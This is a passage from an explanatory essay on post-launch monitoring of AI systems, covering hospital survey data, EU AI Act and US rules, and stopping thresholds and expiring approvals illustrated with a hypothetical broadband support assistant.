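| Hospitals that checked their predictive models | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| After launch | not asked | 58% | 79% |

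Nong's figures nearly match the first column, so they are probably also for hospitals that checked most or all of their models. Comparing the 61% with the 82% would therefore make progress look faster than it was.

The 79% figure is less reassuring than it looks. Another 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital monitored its models after launch, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. Only about half of hospitals responded, and those that did described their own practice.

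*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models were separate from the patient record system. In this wider group, 53% monitored most or all of their models after launch. A third did none of the three checks for most of their models, and more than a quarter of that third had already begun to use generative AI.

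None of these surveys counted checks on patient benefit separately from other monitoring, so the share of hospitals that make such checks is unknown, but it is probably well below 58%. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), draws on the experience of a group of health-care organizations and treats a model's accuracy, patients' outcomes and clinicians' use of the tool as separate things to monitor. IHI considers outcomes the best test of real-world value, but adds that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money to monitor comprehensively.

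In 74% of hospitals, several people or groups were accountable for evaluating predictive models, most often a special committee (66%) or the heads of departments (60%). IHI describes organizations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. Each can notice things the others would miss. But when people share responsibility, each may assume someone else will decide to switch the model off.

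Vendors and customers also have to divide the monitoring. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), whose authors mostly work at Google, proposes that developers track drift and stability while the organizations that adopt a product track safety and use. The paper argues that waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough, and it treats monitoring of health outcomes as a long-term ideal. Until someone does that monitoring, this division leaves nobody responsible for checking whether patients are better off.

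### What the law requires

Monitoring rules differ in who has to check and in what they have to look for.

| Rule | Who checks | Harm | Performance | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Yes | Against the provider's instructions | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency | Yes | Yes | Stated before launch |
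| EU medical-device law | Manufacturer | Yes | Yes | Yes, for patients |
| US medical-device reporting | Manufacturer | Yes | Some malfunctions | No |

The AI Act's main monitoring duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The broadband assistant would not normally count as one. Article 72, reproduced in its current form in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. A hiring tool could meet all of these requirements without saving a company any time or finding it better employees.

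Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use a system, to monitor it on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. In the Act, "intended purpose" means the use that the provider intends, not the deployer's own goal.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed part of this. Article 26 and the requirements that providers have to check will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The European Union's stated reasons were late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

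Article 72 is in a different chapter and kept its original date, August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists it as in force for AI in some regulated products. But providers would now be checking compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, so it is unclear how much a provider has to do before the end of 2027. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans, in place of a binding one originally due in February 2026.

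Many older systems will be exempt from these duties for longer. If a type of system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, companies can generally keep selling and using it without new obligations as long as its design stays the same. This leaves a large gap in the rules' coverage of quiet failure, because a change in a system's surroundings can stop it from serving its purpose even if its design stays the same.

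Providers must also report serious incidents. The Act's definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A few thousand customers losing broadband would probably not qualify, and a slow decline has no single event to report. Automated monitoring has gaps even for sudden failures. The same paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

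In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to write an assessment before they use AI that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. The assessment must include the system's intended purpose and expected benefit. After launch, the agency must monitor performance and adverse effects, and stop using a system that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices. Requiring agencies to write down the expected benefit is an advance on the AI Act. An agency could choose to compare results with that benefit later, but the monitoring duty itself covers performance and harm.

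European medical-device law goes further by requiring manufacturers to keep collecting data after a device's release and use it to update their judgment of whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Benefit here means a measurable improvement in patients' health or care, which is much closer to a hospital's purpose than accuracy is. However, the manufacturer judges the device across all its customers, and a device that is useful on average can still fail to help patients at a particular hospital.

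American medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. These reports mostly reveal harm. Some software that advises doctors does not legally count as a device.

### Tying monitoring to a decision

One workshop participant asked NIST who could act on a problem once monitoring had found it. The National Audit Office's advice to ask how a pilot's evidence will decide its future raises the same issue, and it applies equally to a system that has run for years. An organization can settle the matter before launch with four arrangements:

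- a written purpose, with a measure of the result the organization wants
- a named owner of the decision, who did not propose the system
- a stopping threshold
- an approval that expires on a fixed date unless the owner renews it on new evidence.

The owner should be someone other than the sponsor because some experiments on self-justification suggest that people find it hard to judge their own choices. Banks already separate these roles for their quantitative models. Chang and colleagues describe three lines of defense, in which risk managers and internal auditors check the work of the staff who run the models. An outsider knows less about the daily work and will need the sponsor's help to understand the figures, but the sponsor should not make the decision.

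Thresholds are easier to agree on before launch, when nobody has bad figures to explain away. IHI recommends thresholds that trigger a formal re-evaluation of whether to keep using a tool. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want clinical and development teams to set passing thresholds together for each application, based on its risks, rather than use a universal cutoff. Some laboratory evidence suggests that such limits help. In an experiment Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw published in 1992, people who had to set minimum targets in advance were less inclined to keep funding a failing product.

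An AI system normally runs until someone makes a case against it, so an employee who keeps quiet about bad results helps to keep it running. If approval for the system expires, the system must stop unless someone presents evidence that it should continue.

These arguments are plausible but lack direct evidence. The experiments concern imaginary investments, and the recommendations from IHI and Google rest on professional judgment. A convincing test would compare similar departments with and without expiring approvals, and measure how long failing systems stayed in use and how many useful ones were lost.

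### The broadband assistant with a stopping rule

Suppose the broadband company had adopted all four arrangements. Before launch, it writes down that the assistant's purpose is for more customers to have a working connection a week later than if they had gone straight to an agent. The owner is the finance director, who did not choose the assistant and earns no bonus for deflection. Every month, 500 randomly chosen customers still go straight to agents, and the company tests everyone's line after a week.

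If the repair rate with the assistant is at least three percentage points below the agents' rate for two months in a row, the finance director must hold a review. Unless the support team finds and fixes the cause within a month, the assistant will answer only questions about bills. The approval lasts for one year.

In the original example, the repair rate with the assistant fell from 82% to 59% over the year, while agents stayed at 80%. If the assistant's rate fell steadily, the threshold would most likely trigger a review in the fifth or sixth month. Compared with using agents alone, the company would have lost about 1,800 repairs by the end of the sixth month and nearly 12,000 by the end of the thirteenth.

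The annual renewal is useful for smaller problems. Suppose the assistant settles at 78%, two points below the agents. That means 190 fewer repairs a month, but random monthly variation could easily delay reaching the threshold for more than a year. At renewal, the finance director has results for 6,000 customers who went straight to agents, enough to measure the gap to within about one percentage point. She can then decide whether the savings on wages are worth the lost repairs.

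The expiry date is credible only if human agents can take the work back, so the launch plan needs either a budget to rehire and retrain them or a limit on how many the company can let go in the first year.

### Objections

Checking a small tool may not be worth the money. Suppose a tool costs £30,000 a year, has a one in five chance of ceasing to help in any given year, and would then stay in use for two more years before anyone noticed. A yearly check that caught every such failure immediately would save an average of £12,000 a year. If the check costs more than that, it isn't worth doing unless a failing tool would also cause harm. IHI suggests sorting tools by risk, so that appointment-scheduling software gets less attention than a model that influences treatment. For the smallest tools, it may be enough to set an expiry date and have one person spend an hour considering whether anyone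 would miss the tool.

False alarms are another drawback, and the broadband company limits them by requiring two bad months in a row. If the assistant and the agents were equally good, chance alone would produce a three-point shortfall in about one month out of 20. A company that acted on a single month would have a nearly 50% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Requiring two consecutive months reduces this to about 3%, but when the problem is real, customers get an extra month of poor service. A false alarm also does less damage if it leads to a review instead of an automatic shutdown.

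Stopping thresholds, like other targets, are subject to Goodhart's law, and managers can game them. A sponsor who helps to set the threshold may argue for a number that the system can hardly miss, such as a repair rate of 50%. Comparing the assistant with agents avoids this, but it gives the support department a reason to serve the 500 customers badly. It helps if agents cannot tell which callers belong to this group, and if someone outside the department tests the lines. Neither precaution is perfect, so the finance director should sometimes phone a few customers herself.

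A written purpose could also hold an organization to a goal that it has rightly given up. If the broadband company decides that the assistant should mainly keep customers informed during large outages, the repair rate is the wrong test. The finance director can sign off a new purpose and measure, but the assistant then needs a new approval. She should also record how well it was serving the old purpose, so that the change does not hide an earlier failure. She might still accept a new purpose because it is convenient, and nobody could tell that from the signed document.
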